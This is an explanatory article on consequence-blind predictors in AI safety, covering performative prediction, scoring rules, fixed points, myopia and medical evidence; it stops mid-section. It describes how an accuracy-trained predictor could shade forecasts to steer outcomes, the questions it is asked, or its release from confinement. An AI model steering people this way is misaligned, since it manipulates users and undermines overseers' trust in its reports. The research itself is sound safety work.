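# Consequence-blind predictors: how a prediction can change its own chance of coming true, and how to build an AI that ignores this

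## What a consequence-blind predictor is and why one would want it

A consequence-blind predictor is an AI system that chooses its forecasts without regard to the effects of making them. The idea comes from AI safety research, where a long-standing proposal is to make a very capable AI safer by only letting it answer questions, so that it cannot move money, send messages or run machines. But its answers still change the world when people act on them, and a system under pressure to be accurate might end up choosing answers for the changes they cause.

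Rubi Hudson and Johannes Treutlein's *Underspecification of Oracle AI* (2023), the essay that named the property, uses share prices to illustrate the problem. Suppose traders trust a forecasting system and ask it where the market is heading. If it forecasts a rise, they buy and prices rise, and if it forecasts a fall, they sell and prices fall. Either forecast would come true once the traders heard it, so an instruction to be accurate doesn't determine which one the system should give, even though the choice matters a great deal to anyone who owns shares.

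### The basic terms

*Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) uses the word "oracle" for an AI that does nothing except answer questions. A predictor is a system that outputs a forecast, usually a probability for each possible outcome. An oracle that answers "70%" when asked for the chance of rain tomorrow is a predictor. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) also treats large language models as predictors, because they learn by predicting text.

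Training a predictor requires a way to grade it. A proper scoring rule is a grading formula under which a forecaster does best, on average, by reporting exactly what it believes. One such rule sets the penalty equal to the square of the error. Under this rule, a forecaster who believes the chance of rain is 70% has an expected penalty of 0.21 if it reports 70%, and 0.25 if it reports 90%. Reporting one's true belief is guaranteed to be best only if the forecast does not affect the outcome, a condition weather forecasters never have to think about.

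Forecasts that break this condition are called performative. *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, a 2026 survey of the field, traces the word to the philosophy of language, where a "performative utterance", such as a promise, does something rather than describing something. In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) model such forecasts with a response function f, where f(p) is the chance of the event after the forecast p is announced. In their example, a newspaper's AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers consider the forecast when deciding whether to withdraw their money. Under their formula, if the newspaper announces 50%, the chance of a run becomes 47.6%, so the forecast is slightly wrong. If it announces 10%, 60% or 90%, the chance becomes exactly the number announced. Forecasts for which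 f(p) = p are called fixed points.

For some questions, no forecast would be accurate once announced. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, a 2025 paper, describes a simplified Covid case in which the authorities impose measures whenever the announced probability of an outbreak exceeds one half. The measures always prevent the outbreak, and without them it always happens, so any forecast above one half makes the true probability zero and any other forecast makes it one.

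A consequence-aware predictor takes f into account when it chooses p, while a consequence-blind predictor chooses p as though its choice would not affect the rest of the world. If asked about the bank, an aware predictor would compare the consequences of printing 10%, 60% and 90%. A blind one would report the chance of a run implied by the bank's books and the mood of its depositors.

People respond to forecasts about themselves, even poor ones. Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, offered participants a box with one dollar in it and a second box with either three dollars or nothing. They told participants that an AI had already predicted their choice and had filled the second box only if it expected them to take that box alone. Since the contents could no longer change, taking both boxes always paid a dollar more. Yet 41% of participants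 took only the second box, compared with 26% when a random wheel had determined its contents. In a further experiment, 201 people played five rounds against an "AI" that made the same prediction every time, yet its accuracy rose from 50.7% to 59.2%. Some of that rise is probably ordinary learning, because participants whom the system always expected to take both boxes kept finding the second box empty. The stakes were also tiny, and neither experiment used a real predictor. Still, a developer who looked only at the accuracy figures would have thought the system was getting better at predicting.

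### The argument for blindness

Rewarding a predictor for accuracy favours forecasts that make the outcome more predictable, whether or not that outcome is good. At a fixed point p, the expected squared penalty is p(1 − p). For the bank, this is 0.24 at the 60% forecast and 0.09 at either 10% or 90%. A predictor chosen for its score therefore does better with either of the extreme forecasts, which make the bank's future more certain, than with the 60% forecast. The two extreme forecasts score the same, even though the bank will probably survive under one and collapse under the other.

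For a single bank, this would be a nuisance. Safety researchers worry about much more capable systems that many people consult about many things. Hudson and Treutlein observe that life is fairly chaotic, so the most predictable worlds may be ones in which all humans are dead or controlled by a hostile superintelligence. Hubinger and colleagues similarly note that live humans are harder to predict than dead ones. They think a model could plausibly maximise predictive accuracy, though they do not assume that models generally will, and they would expect a model that maximised some other, unknown quantity to be even more dangerous.

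One possible reply is that people would refuse to carry out a plan if the forecast said it would end in disaster, so the forecasts that come true will tend to be pleasant. Hudson and Treutlein give this some weight, because a forecast has to look good enough for its readers to go along with it, but nothing pushes it to look ever better at the expense of being good. Hubinger and colleagues are more doubtful, because humans are poor judges of complicated, distant futures. Both groups also concede that a forecast can come true even when everyone dislikes it. A shareholder who hears that prices will fall is better off selling, whatever the other shareholders do. This problem seems the hardest to get around, since it arises even when readers understand the situation perfectly well.

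For a predictor to choose the better fixed point, someone would have to specify which outcomes are better for people. Oracles appealed to researchers largely because they seemed to avoid the problem of giving an AI the right values, and Hudson and Treutlein point out that a rule for picking good futures brings that problem back. According to Hubinger and colleagues, anyone who could write such a rule and train on it would in effect have built an agent, a system that acts to bring about goals. The best answer is also sometimes not a fixed point. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) gives the example of an oracle asked to identify future risks, whose users want warnings that turn out false because people heeded them.

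A blind predictor is supposed to avoid the dilemma by treating the rest of the world as unaffected by its forecast. Only one forecast is then correct, the one that matches its beliefs, and the predictor has no reason to prefer one future to another. Oesterheld and colleagues study how to get predictors to report fixed points, but they agree that a superhuman oracle would ideally not think about how to influence the world at all.

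In *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, Heitzig (2026) argues against removing an oracle's influence, since people consult an oracle to be influenced by its answer. In Heitzig's example, a founder asks how likely her start-up is to succeed. Her investors will also read the answer, and 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9 would each come true if announced. Whichever number the oracle picks, it has made a decision about her company "on grounds the question never supplied". Heitzig would have the oracle report a set of probabilities that a rule fixes in advance, so that it still influences people but no longer makes that decision. Heitzig and proponents of consequence-blind predictors disagree about the remedy but much less about the danger, since both want to prevent a predictor from choosing among futures.

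Heitzig is right that blindness can make a prediction less accurate. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) gives the example of companies that earn 70% of what they would have earned without a forecast, plus 60% of the profit an oracle announces for them. If a company would have earned 6, an oracle that ignores the effect of its own announcement forecasts 6, and the company then earns 7.8. Only a forecast of 10.5 would be correct after publication. When readers react this strongly, a blind forecast can be badly off, and anyone who wants blindness has to accept that in exchange for safety. When they hardly react, as with weather forecasts, blindness makes almost no difference to accuracy.

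### Where the idea came from

The puzzle is older than AI. Heitzig traces it to a debate among economists and philosophers, from Oskar Morgenstern in 1928 to Karl Popper in 1957, about whether anyone can predict social events in public. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, answered the sceptics by proving that at least one correct public forecast exists if people's reactions vary smoothly enough with the forecast. They did not address what a forecaster might do when several forecasts would be correct.

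That question came up once people began to imagine very capable oracles. Karnofsky's 2012 critique *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, posted on the forum LessWrong, distinguished "agent" AI from "tool" AI. A tool, like Google Maps, works out the best option and displays it, and the user decides what to do. Karnofsky saw no reason to expect manipulation from such a system. Forum commenters argued about whether this held for predictors. Some thought a predictor would search for the most accurate answer without considering the effects of giving it, unless an engineer deliberately built that in. Others replied that a system's own behaviour is one more fact about the world, and the system has a lot of data on it, so a general-purpose predictor might well take it into account by default. Both sides agreed that a firmer answer would depend on the algorithm. One commenter suggested having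 the oracle predict what would happen if it printed a blank page.

Armstrong and O'Rourke turned such an idea into a design. They planned for the worst case, in which the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent and at least one of its possible answers would get it released from confinement. Their counterfactual oracle answers as if nobody would ever read its answer. As the forum debate continued, John_Maxwell (2019) asked in *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)* whether an imagined forecasting machine would need to be aware of itself for its forecasts to become self-fulfilling.

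By January 2023 there were several partial remedies and no word for what they had in common. Hudson and Treutlein supplied one. Predicting a world without the answer in it, caring only about the present question and ignoring links with copies of oneself each make an oracle safer, they argued, to the extent that each makes it blind to some of its own effects. The same month both of them appeared among the authors of *Conditioning Predictive Models*, where Hubinger and colleagues devote a short section to consequence-blindness. They call it the ideal and, a few lines later, "a somewhat nebulous concept", because a prediction can affect outcomes in so many ways. They name four:

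- The people who asked for the prediction react to it, and their reactions change what happens.
- Other AI systems forecast what the predictor will answer, and people or machines act on those forecasts.
- The predictor coordinates with other agents, including past and future versions of itself, without any contact between them, because their choices depend on one another.
- The answer changes which questions people ask next, and how many.

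Hubinger and colleagues say that these four channels are examples, not a comprehensive list. This gap is serious for a safety property, because a predictor that ignored all four but responded to a fifth could still steer outcomes through a channel its designers had not identified.

### Blindness is not ignorance

A consequence-blind predictor can know how forecasts affect people, and it would be of little use to an economist or a public health agency if it didn't. In Hudson and Treutlein's account, a blind oracle can have an accurate model of the world, including the machine it runs on, but it does not connect that machine to the choice it is now making. It could correctly describe how depositors would respond to a printed forecast of 90% and still not use that knowledge in deciding what to print.

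Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, build a research programme on a similar separation. Their predictor may forecast the effects of its own published outputs like any other event, but its training must give it no incentive to favour some effects over others, a requirement they call consequence invariance. If several forecasts would each come true if published, separate code that humans can audit chooses between them.

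Conversely, asking about another world does not make the answerer ignore the effects of their answer in this one. Hudson and Treutlein mention a person asked who would win a fight between Harry Potter and Superman. The person knows the fight is fictional but may still pick the answer that will impress their friends.

A predictor that is unaware of itself is not necessarily safe either. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren't Always About Self-Awareness*, the sequel to John_Maxwell's post, describes a machine that doesn't know it writes its forecasts and only checks them for consistency. It drafts a forecast of X, then works out that publishing this forecast would lead to X′ instead. According to its records, the machine's forecasts always come true, so it concludes that the draft is mistaken and replaces X with X′. But publishing X′ would lead to something else again, so the machine keeps revising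 until it reaches a fixed point, a forecast that would come true if published, without ever having tried to influence anybody.

Hudson and Treutlein see the same possibility in a blind oracle that models the machine it runs on. The oracle predicts a world containing a copy of itself, which predicts a world containing another copy, and so on. They find this worrying because nobody knows which fixed point would result, though less worrying than deliberate selection of a fixed point. They suggest having the oracle predict a world in which a fixed guess, or the output of a much simpler system, replaces its own forecasts wherever they would appear. This stops the regress and leaves a single answer, but the forecast then depends on the replacement, and they leave open what the replacement should be.

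## How readers' reactions change what comes true

The most obvious way a forecast can change its own chance of coming true is through the people who read it and act on it. Researchers understand this channel better than the others because they can write it as a short formula and, in some settings, measure it.

The theory of scoring rules mostly left out the effect a forecast can have on the event it predicts. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* notes that McCarthy explicitly assumed in 1956 that neither the forecaster nor the person who wants the forecast can influence the event. Oesterheld and colleagues drop this assumption. In their model, the forecaster (a person or an AI) knows the response function f, and so knows how each forecast would change the true chance, but the person who asked for the forecast does not know f.

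Let S(p, q) be the average score of a forecast p when the event has probability q. In the ordinary theory, q doesn't depend on p, and the best forecast is p = q. When readers react to the forecast, the event's probability becomes f(p), so the forecaster expects a score of S(p, f(p)). Changing p then changes both the forecast and the probability it is meant to estimate.

### Why an inaccurate forecast can score best

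The squared-error penalty from the weather example makes the problem easy to see. If the forecaster announces p and the true chance is q, the expected penalty is

(q − p)² + q(1 − q).

The term (q − p)² is the penalty for predicting a probability p that differs from q. The term q(1 − q) is the penalty from the event's own uncertainty, which even a perfect forecaster incurs. It is largest when q is one half and falls to zero as q approaches zero or one. A forecaster can lower the total penalty only by moving p closer to q, unless the forecaster can also affect q, in which case pushing q toward zero or one can lower it too by making the outcome more certain.

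Suppose that an event has a 60% chance of happening if the forecast is 60%, and that every extra point in the forecast raises the true chance by 0.4 points, so f(p) = 0.6 + 0.4(p − 0.6). The only accurate forecast is the fixed point, 60%, and its expected penalty is 0.24. If the forecaster announces 80% instead, the true chance rises to 68%. The 12-point error adds 0.0144 to the penalty, but the event is now more certain, which reduces the part of the penalty due to uncertainty from 0.24 to 0.2176. The total is 0.232, the lowest possible for any forecast. (Oesterheld and colleagues use the quadratic score, which equals one minus twice this penalty and rises from 0.52 to 0.536.) The best-scoring forecast therefore raises the true chance from 60% to 68% and overstates it as 80%.

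The example is typical. Near a fixed point, a small exaggeration adds very little penalty, because the penalty is the square of a small error, while the gain from added certainty is roughly proportional to the exaggeration. If the forecaster above announces 61%, the error adds 0.000036 to its expected penalty and the added certainty removes about 0.0008, over twenty times as much. Exaggerating therefore helps unless readers don't react at all near the fixed point, or the fixed point is exactly 50%, where a small push in either direction barely changes the uncertainty.

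Oesterheld and colleagues prove two general versions of this. First, take any strictly proper scoring rule (one under which only an honest forecast gets the best expected score when forecasts have no effect) and any probability strictly between 0 and 1. There is a response function for which that probability is the only accurate forecast, yet another forecast scores better. This holds even when readers' reactions move the true chance by less than the forecast moved. Second, if the response function is drawn at random from a reasonably smooth distribution, the chance that the best-scoring forecast is also accurate is zero, unless that forecast rules out some outcome completely.

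Switching to another standard scoring rule therefore doesn't solve the problem. A reply under *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points*, a forum post on this result, explains that getting honest forecasts in the ordinary case, where readers don't react, requires a strictly proper rule, and every such rule fails for some readers who do react. Specially designed rules can shrink the error on yes-or-no questions but can't remove it for every kind of question. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, had already used a more specific model of how people respond to show that proper rules can reward experts for manipulating the world.

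Not everyone regards this as a defect. Machine learning researchers call the best-scoring forecast performatively optimal, and *Dissecting Performative Prediction* describes it as typically more desirable than a stable solution because it achieves the lowest possible error. That makes sense for a bank that wants few surprises from its loans, but it is harder to defend when the forecaster lowers its error by changing other people's lives. *Optimal classification with outcome performativity* (2025) shows that when a system sorts people into a favoured and an unfavoured class and their behaviour depends on the class, the most accurate rule can be to favour the people least likely to have the good outcome.

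### The bank and the hospital

For the newspaper that forecasts a bank run, the response function is f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9), which equals p only at 10%, 60% and 90%, where one of the brackets is zero. If we compare only the accurate forecasts, as before, 10% and 90% tie for the best score. But a forecaster that cares only about its score can announce any number, so it has no reason to limit itself to accurate forecasts.

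| Forecast of a run | True chance after publication | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.1% | 0.081 |
| 3% | 8.2% | 0.078 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.090 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.240 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.090 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.054 |

The best-scoring forecast is a 100% chance of a bank run, and publishing it makes a run about 95% likely. If the newspaper had printed 10% instead, the chance of a run would have been exactly 10%, and the bank would probably have survived.

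The calculation doesn't depend on whether bank runs are bad. Predicting a run scores best because, under this formula, a forecast of certain disaster brings depositors closer to certainty than a forecast of certain calm does. If the middle fixed point were 40% instead of 60%, the best-scoring forecast would be that the bank is perfectly safe. What happens to the bank therefore depends on a detail of how its depositors react to forecasts, which nobody at the newspaper chose or perhaps even knows.

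The result does not depend much on the penalty either. Developers train large language models with a logarithmic scoring rule, under which a forecast of 100% that turns out wrong carries an infinite penalty. A forecaster scored this way would stay below 100%, but its best forecast for the same depositors is still about 97%, which makes a run about 94% likely.

The bank's case has more than one accurate forecast, but in other cases no forecast is accurate. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) describes an intensive care unit that gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. For one type of patient, the risk is 90% without the extra care and 20% with it. If the forecast is 70% or lower, the patient doesn't get the extra care and the true risk is 90%. If the forecast is higher, the patient gets the extra care and the true risk is 20%. Because of the threshold, no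 forecast matches the risk it produces, as in the Covid case.

Some forecasts still score better than others. The best is exactly 70%, the highest forecast that doesn't trigger the extra care. The expected penalty is then 0.13, and nine patients in ten die. If the predictor announces 90%, the risk these patients would face without help, the staff step in and only two in ten die, but the expected penalty is 0.65, five times as high. The forecast with the best score therefore leads to the most deaths. Hudson notes, however, that training by small successive corrections would swing back and forth across the threshold here without settling on any answer.

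Rewarding accuracy does not always work against patients. It favours whichever outcome the predictor can make more certain, which in this hospital is death. But for people who are fairly likely to survive anyway, treatment makes survival more certain, so a predictor might score better by raising the alarm.

### How far off the forecast can be

If readers barely react, a forecaster can gain little by exaggerating. Oesterheld and colleagues give a general bound on the gap between the best-scoring forecast and the truth. The gap is at most the strength of readers' reactions, multiplied by how steeply an accurate forecaster's score improves as outcomes become more certain, and divided by how sharply the scoring rule penalizes misreporting.

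For yes-or-no questions with the squared-error penalty, the error is at most the forecast's distance from 50% multiplied by the number of points the true chance moves for each point the forecast moves. In the earlier example, the forecast of 80% is 30 points from 50% and the true chance moves 0.4 points per point, so the error can be at most 12 points. The true chance is 68%, so the error is exactly 12 points. No forecast is more than 50 points from 50%, so if readers move the true chance by only a tenth of a point per point, the error is at most five points.

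But a forecast with a small error can still have a large influence on the outcome. In the table below, the accurate forecast stays at 60% and only the strength of readers' reactions varies.

| Change in true chance per point of forecast | Best-scoring forecast | True chance that results | Error | Shift away from 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 61.3% | 60.1% | 1.1 points | 0.1 points |
| 0.2 | 63.3% | 60.7% | 2.7 points | 0.7 points |
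| 0.4 | 80% | 68% | 12 points | 8 points |
| 0.6 | 100% | 84% | 16 points | 24 points |
| 0.9 | 100% | 96% | 4 points | 36 points |

When readers react weakly, both the error and the shift are negligible. As reactions strengthen, both grow, and the forecaster starts to claim certainty. When reactions are very strong, the error shrinks again, because almost any forecast comes nearly true. Oesterheld and colleagues see this pattern in their simulations of yes-or-no questions, where the largest error falls once the event's chance moves by more than about half a point for each point the forecast moves. The last row should worry safety researchers most, because an auditor who compared forecasts with outcomes would find an error of only four points, although the forecaster had moved the chance of the event by 36 points.

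A companion bound limits the distance between the best-scoring forecast and the accurate one, but the limit becomes too loose to be useful as the reaction approaches a one-point change in the event's probability for each one-point change in the forecast. The mathematics is therefore reassuring about forecasts that people mostly ignore, but provides very little reassurance about forecasts that they follow closely.

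Oesterheld and colleagues also simulated questions with five possible outcomes. For each simulation they drew five random probability distributions, one per outcome, and took the true distribution to be their average, weighted by the forecast probabilities. They then searched for the best-scoring forecast and measured its inaccuracy as the straight-line distance between its probabilities and the true distribution that resulted. They ran 1,000 cases and abandoned 52 in which the search took longer than two minutes. In the remaining 948, the average inaccuracy was 0.100, which could mean, for example, that the forecast was about seven points too high on one outcome and seven points too low on another. Inaccuracy exceeded 0.138 in a quarter of the cases. The best-scoring forecast was on average 0.152 away from the accurate forecast, the one that would have matched the distribution it produced.

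The strength of readers' reactions was less correlated with inaccuracy than one might expect, at only 0.31. The location of the accurate forecast mattered more, though less reliably. The general bound on the error was very loose, exceeding the actual error by about 0.4 on average. A version that accounts for the forecast's confidence came within 0.064 of the actual error on average, but it can be calculated only once the forecast is known.

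These are toy cases in which readers' reactions are linear and the forecaster knows them perfectly and finds the best answer. A real system would know less about its readers, so it would probably exaggerate less skillfully but still have a reason to exaggerate.

### Measured effects on people

The depositors and patients above are invented. The best evidence of how strongly real people respond to forecasts comes from medicine, where researchers can randomly decide who sees one. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2026) contrasts two hospital situations. A model's prediction that a patient will soon be readmitted can defeat itself, because staff may respond by arranging follow-up care that keeps the patient at home. A prediction that a patient will die can fulfil itself, because doctors may respond by withdrawing life-saving treatment.

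*AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (2024) reports a trial in which predicting patients' deaths helped prevent them. The trial involved 39 physicians and 15,965 hospital patients. An AI analysed electrical traces of the patients' hearts and flagged people at high risk of dying, and physicians in the intervention group received its report and a warning. Within 90 days, 3.6% of patients in that group had died, compared with 4.3% in the control group. The benefit was mostly among patients whose traces the AI had classed as high-risk. Their death rate was about 31% lower than that of similar patients whose doctors received no warning, and they also received more intensive care. The trial does not establish exactly how the warnings saved lives, and the uncertainty range for the overall reduction in deaths runs from 1% to 30%.

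This trial was the only randomised one in the systematic review *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* to report lower mortality as its main outcome. Another trial, *Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis and prognostication in low ejection fraction using electrocardiograms*, tested an AI for detecting hearts that pump too little blood. Mortality was 4.3% with the AI and 4.5% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The share of patients who had a heart ultrasound hardly differed either, at 17.1% and 17.3%. Plausibly, the forecast did not affect deaths because it did not change what doctors did.

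A response function can also change over time. *Monitoring machine learning-based risk prediction algorithms in the presence of performativity* discusses TREWS, a warning system for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. TREWS reduced deaths in hospital by making high-risk patients more likely to receive antibiotics, but whether clinicians engaged with its alerts depended on their earlier experience with it. If their trust grows, the same forecast will have a larger effect later. A developer who measured weak reactions at launch would then be basing the bound above on an outdated measurement.

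A search ranking acts as a forecast of which page the user will want, though it isn't a probability. In *An engine not a camera*, Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024) built a browser extension that randomly rearranged the results people saw. Over five months they collected about 57,000 searches from more than 80 participants. Moving Google's top result down one place cut its clicks by 42% on average, and moving it down two places cut them by more than half. When the researchers also added advertisements or shopping boxes above it, the loss reached 66%. The sample of people was small, but they were doing their ordinary searches, and random assignment rules out page quality as the explanation for the lost clicks. An engineer who used clicks to judge a ranking would therefore be partly measuring the ranking's own effect.

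Lending is a standard example in this literature, but the evidence is thinner. In the usual account, a bank predicts a high risk of default and charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2026) models a different mechanism, in which higher rates drive away safer borrowers and leave the bank with riskier ones. Its lending experiment uses synthetic data, so it shows that the mechanism is coherent but does not measure the size of the effect in any actual market.

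Naito and Shirado found a subtler reaction in their box experiments. In a follow-up with 601 people, between 42% and 45% took only the second box when they believed an AI had filled it, compared with 15.3% when they believed a random process had. This effect was larger than in the first comparison with a random wheel. In written scenarios about job interviews, phone data and freelance work, 26.7% of choices followed the same pattern when an AI had made a prediction, compared with 10.6% when there was no prediction. The figure was 36.6% when a human expert had made the prediction, so the effect isn't limited to AI.

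In these experiments, participants chose without knowing what the AI had predicted, so they were reacting to the mere existence of a forecast. Because this reaction is the same for every p, the response function f(p) can represent it only as a constant. A predictor therefore couldn't exploit the effect by choosing a different forecast. A consequence-blind predictor would have as much influence of this kind as any other, and the only way to avoid it would be not to tell people that a prediction exists.

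In the repeated version of the experiment, participants did see each prediction after they had chosen, and its content began to affect their later choices. Among people the system always predicted would take both boxes, the share who took only one fell steadily, to 30.6% in the fifth round. Among people it always predicted would take one box, that share showed no clear trend. A predictor rewarded for accuracy would have done better by always predicting "both boxes", without learning anything about the participants.

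### Do forecasts that come true turn out well?

Readers might still stop bad forecasts from coming true, since they can refuse to carry them out. The heart-trace trial gives some support for this. Doctors did not treat the deaths that the AI forecast as inevitable, and some of those deaths did not happen.

But in the same trial, the filter lowers the predictor's score, because every patient whom a warning saves counts as a wrong forecast. A predictor trained to be right about what happens after doctors respond may therefore learn to avoid warnings that doctors can act on, as the best-scoring forecast does in Hudson's hospital. Readers can reject a bad forecast only if they see it and know of a better alternative.

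*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical medical centre that wants to spare some patients with end-stage cancer the side effects of radiotherapy. The centre decides to treat only those with the longest expected survival, using a model that predicts survival from tumour growth rate. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so the model predicts shorter survival for them and the centre stops treating them. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy than slow-growing ones, so the centre has withdrawn the treatment from the patients it helped most. These patients now die even sooner, which makes the model better at telling short survivors from long ones.

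Every doctor in this story has good intentions, and the policy looks sensible, especially as the forecasts keep coming true. Nobody at the centre sees that some patients would have lived longer with treatment. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a similar trap with ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. Suppose a hospital refuses ECMO to patients with a predicted survival below 10%, and this rules out people who have had stem-cell transplants. If ECMO later improves enough to save them, the hospital won't find out, because none of them receives it.

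Both stories are hypothetical, but in simulations without extreme treatment effects, van Amsterdam and colleagues found harmful models that kept or improved their accuracy. They measured accuracy as the ability to rank patients correctly, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In some cases, harmful use of the model raised this figure by more than 0.1. They also found models that helped patients and looked less accurate as a result. A hospital that judged models by accuracy alone might keep a harmful one and withdraw a useful one.

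The box experiment is a small real example. People could win at most a dollar in a round if the system expected them to take both boxes, but three dollars or more if it expected them to take one. The two-box prediction, which left people poorer, was the one that grew more accurate over the five rounds. Participants could not filter it out, because the system had filled the boxes before they chose.

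So the filter works best when someone who reads a forecast of a bad outcome has a remedy they can use without anyone else's cooperation. A doctor who sees an alarming heart trace is in roughly that position. But a depositor who reads that the bank will fail can't prevent it alone, any more than a shareholder can stop a predicted fall in prices.

van Amsterdam and colleagues prove a further result that bears directly on whether one should want forecasts to stay accurate after people act on them. A model is calibrated if, among the patients to whom it gives a 30% chance, 30% have the outcome, and likewise for every other number it gives. In their simplified setting, where doctors previously treated everyone alike and the model divides patients into two groups, suppose that a model is calibrated on the old records and still calibrated once doctors use it. Then it has had no effect on outcomes.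 Either doctors treat each group as they did before, or they have changed a treatment that makes no difference to the group concerned.

When a consequence-blind predictor loses accuracy after publication, this may therefore be a sign that readers are using its forecasts effectively. The size of the loss does not show whether they are using them well. To find that out, van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend giving a random selection of caregivers access to the model and comparing their patients' outcomes with those of patients whose caregivers never see it.

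## How an answer changes which questions are asked next

A forecast can change what people ask next even when it doesn't affect the event it describes. Suppose a ministry asks a predictor what the official count of the autumn harvest will be. The grain is already in the barns, so the forecast can't affect the total, and the response function f is flat. A predictor that optimizes only its score on this question has no incentive to exaggerate. But a forecast of a poor harvest may lead the ministry to ask fifty more questions about bread prices, imports and riots, while a forecast of a normal one may lead to no more questions until spring. A predictor that also optimizes its score on later questions therefore has an incentive to distort its answer to this one.

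### What a myopic predictor ignores

Hudson and Treutlein call a predictor myopic if it optimizes the accuracy of each prediction in isolation. Such a predictor ignores how its answer affects the number and difficulty of later questions, and whether that answer helps earlier forecasts come true. Hubinger and colleagues add that it would never turn the world into a supercomputer to make better predictions later, though it might correctly predict that some other agent would.

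*Open Problems with Myopia* illustrates the idea with a button that gives an agent one point in the present episode and takes away ten in the next. A myopic agent presses the button and ends up nine points worse off. A designer of safe predictors wants this behavior despite the loss, because an agent that doesn't press the button is giving up reward now for the sake of later episodes.

A myopic predictor can still exploit the effect of a forecast on its own outcome. The newspaper's predictor that announced a bank run as certain was perfectly myopic, since everything it gained came from that one question. Hudson and Treutlein therefore think myopia is probably necessary for safety, and possibly close to sufficient, depending on how dangerous it is for a predictor to choose among fixed points. They also warn that a myopic predictor may still favour later questions if it treats its choice as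 evidence about what its copies will choose.

A counterfactual oracle answers as if nobody would read its answer, but it still needs myopia, because the ministry does read the answer and then decides what to ask next. If the oracle's objective includes its performance on later questions, it can distort its description of the world where nobody reads the answer so that the ministry asks easier ones.

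### Two aims that fit the same records

When a developer trains a predictor on historical records, the list of questions is fixed. The answer to the third question can't change the fourth, so the predictor does best overall by answering each one as accurately as possible. A predictor that maximizes total accuracy, one that minimizes total error and a myopic one, which optimizes only its current answer, would all give the same answers. Their answers start to differ only after release, when people choose their next question based on the last answer.

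Hudson and Treutlein point out that a predictor's total accuracy is highest when it receives a rapid stream of questions, preferably easy ones. Its total error is lowest when it receives no more questions. Suppose each answer earns a score between 0 and 1, and its error is 1 minus that score. The predictor can choose among four answers to the ministry.

| Answer | Score now | Questions that follow | Total accuracy | Total error |
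|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.9 | Ten hard ones, 0.6 each | 6.9 | 4.1 |
| Shaded | 0.8 | Ten easy ones, 0.95 each | 10.3 | 0.7 |
| Off-putting | 0.5 | None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Sensational | 0.8 | A hundred hard ones, 0.6 each | 60.8 | 40.2 |

A myopic predictor gives the honest answer, because its score of 0.9 is the best available on the present question. If only the honest and shaded answers were possible, both of the other predictors would give the shaded one, which loses 0.1 now and gains 3.5 later. When all four answers are available, the predictor that minimises total error gives an answer so poor that the ministry stops asking. The predictor that maximises total accuracy gives the sensational answer, because a hundred mediocre scores add up to more than ten excellent ones.

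Whether a predictor aims for more questions or fewer could depend on a detail that hardly matters in ordinary training. Adding a point to every score doesn't change which forecast is best on any single question, so a developer can equally well reward accuracy or penalise error. But if a predictor aims to maximise its total score over its lifetime, the extra point raises the value of every further question. The logarithmic score that developers use for language models is never above zero, so a model with this aim would try to be asked as few questions as possible.

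Averaging the scores instead of adding them up removes the predictor's incentive to be asked more questions, but not its incentive to be asked easier ones. In the table, the shaded answer has the best average, at about 0.94. Hudson and Treutlein also consider a predictor whose only aim is an accurate model of the world, regardless of which questions it is asked. It could make its model more accurate by making the world simpler.

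### Making old forecasts come true

Some forecasts take months to resolve, and a predictor in regular use will answer many other questions in the meantime. Hudson and Treutlein therefore distinguish between aiming for accuracy as judged when the forecast is made and as judged when the outcome is known. The distinction matters when a predictor can influence the outcome after making its forecast.

Suppose that in January a predictor gives a new bridge a 90% chance of opening by July. By April, delays have cut the true chance to 50%, and the city asks the predictor how likely one of the contractors is to finish on time. If the predictor aims for accuracy at the time of each forecast, the January forecast no longer matters and it just answers the April question. If it aims for accuracy at resolution, the January forecast still counts. Under the squared-error penalty, that forecast has an expected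 penalty of 0.81 − 0.8q, where q is the chance that the bridge opens on time. At 50% the penalty is 0.41. If the predictor shifted its answer about the contractor by ten points and this led the city to make a change that raised q to 70%, the penalty would fall to 0.25. That reduction of 0.16 is sixteen times the 0.01 that the shift would add to the April answer's own expected penalty.

The predictor's incentive here happens to match what people want, which is for the bridge to open on time. If the January forecast had been 10%, its expected penalty would be 0.01 + 0.8q, and the predictor would gain by delaying the bridge. In both cases it gains by making the outcome certain, even though it forecast a less extreme probability. A predictor can't change the outcomes in historical records, so both aims produce equally good results in training.

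### Why a short episode does not solve the problem

Hudson and Treutlein are not optimistic that a developer could prevent all this by making the predictor optimize only for the next hour. Their reasons depend on which forecasts count toward the score.

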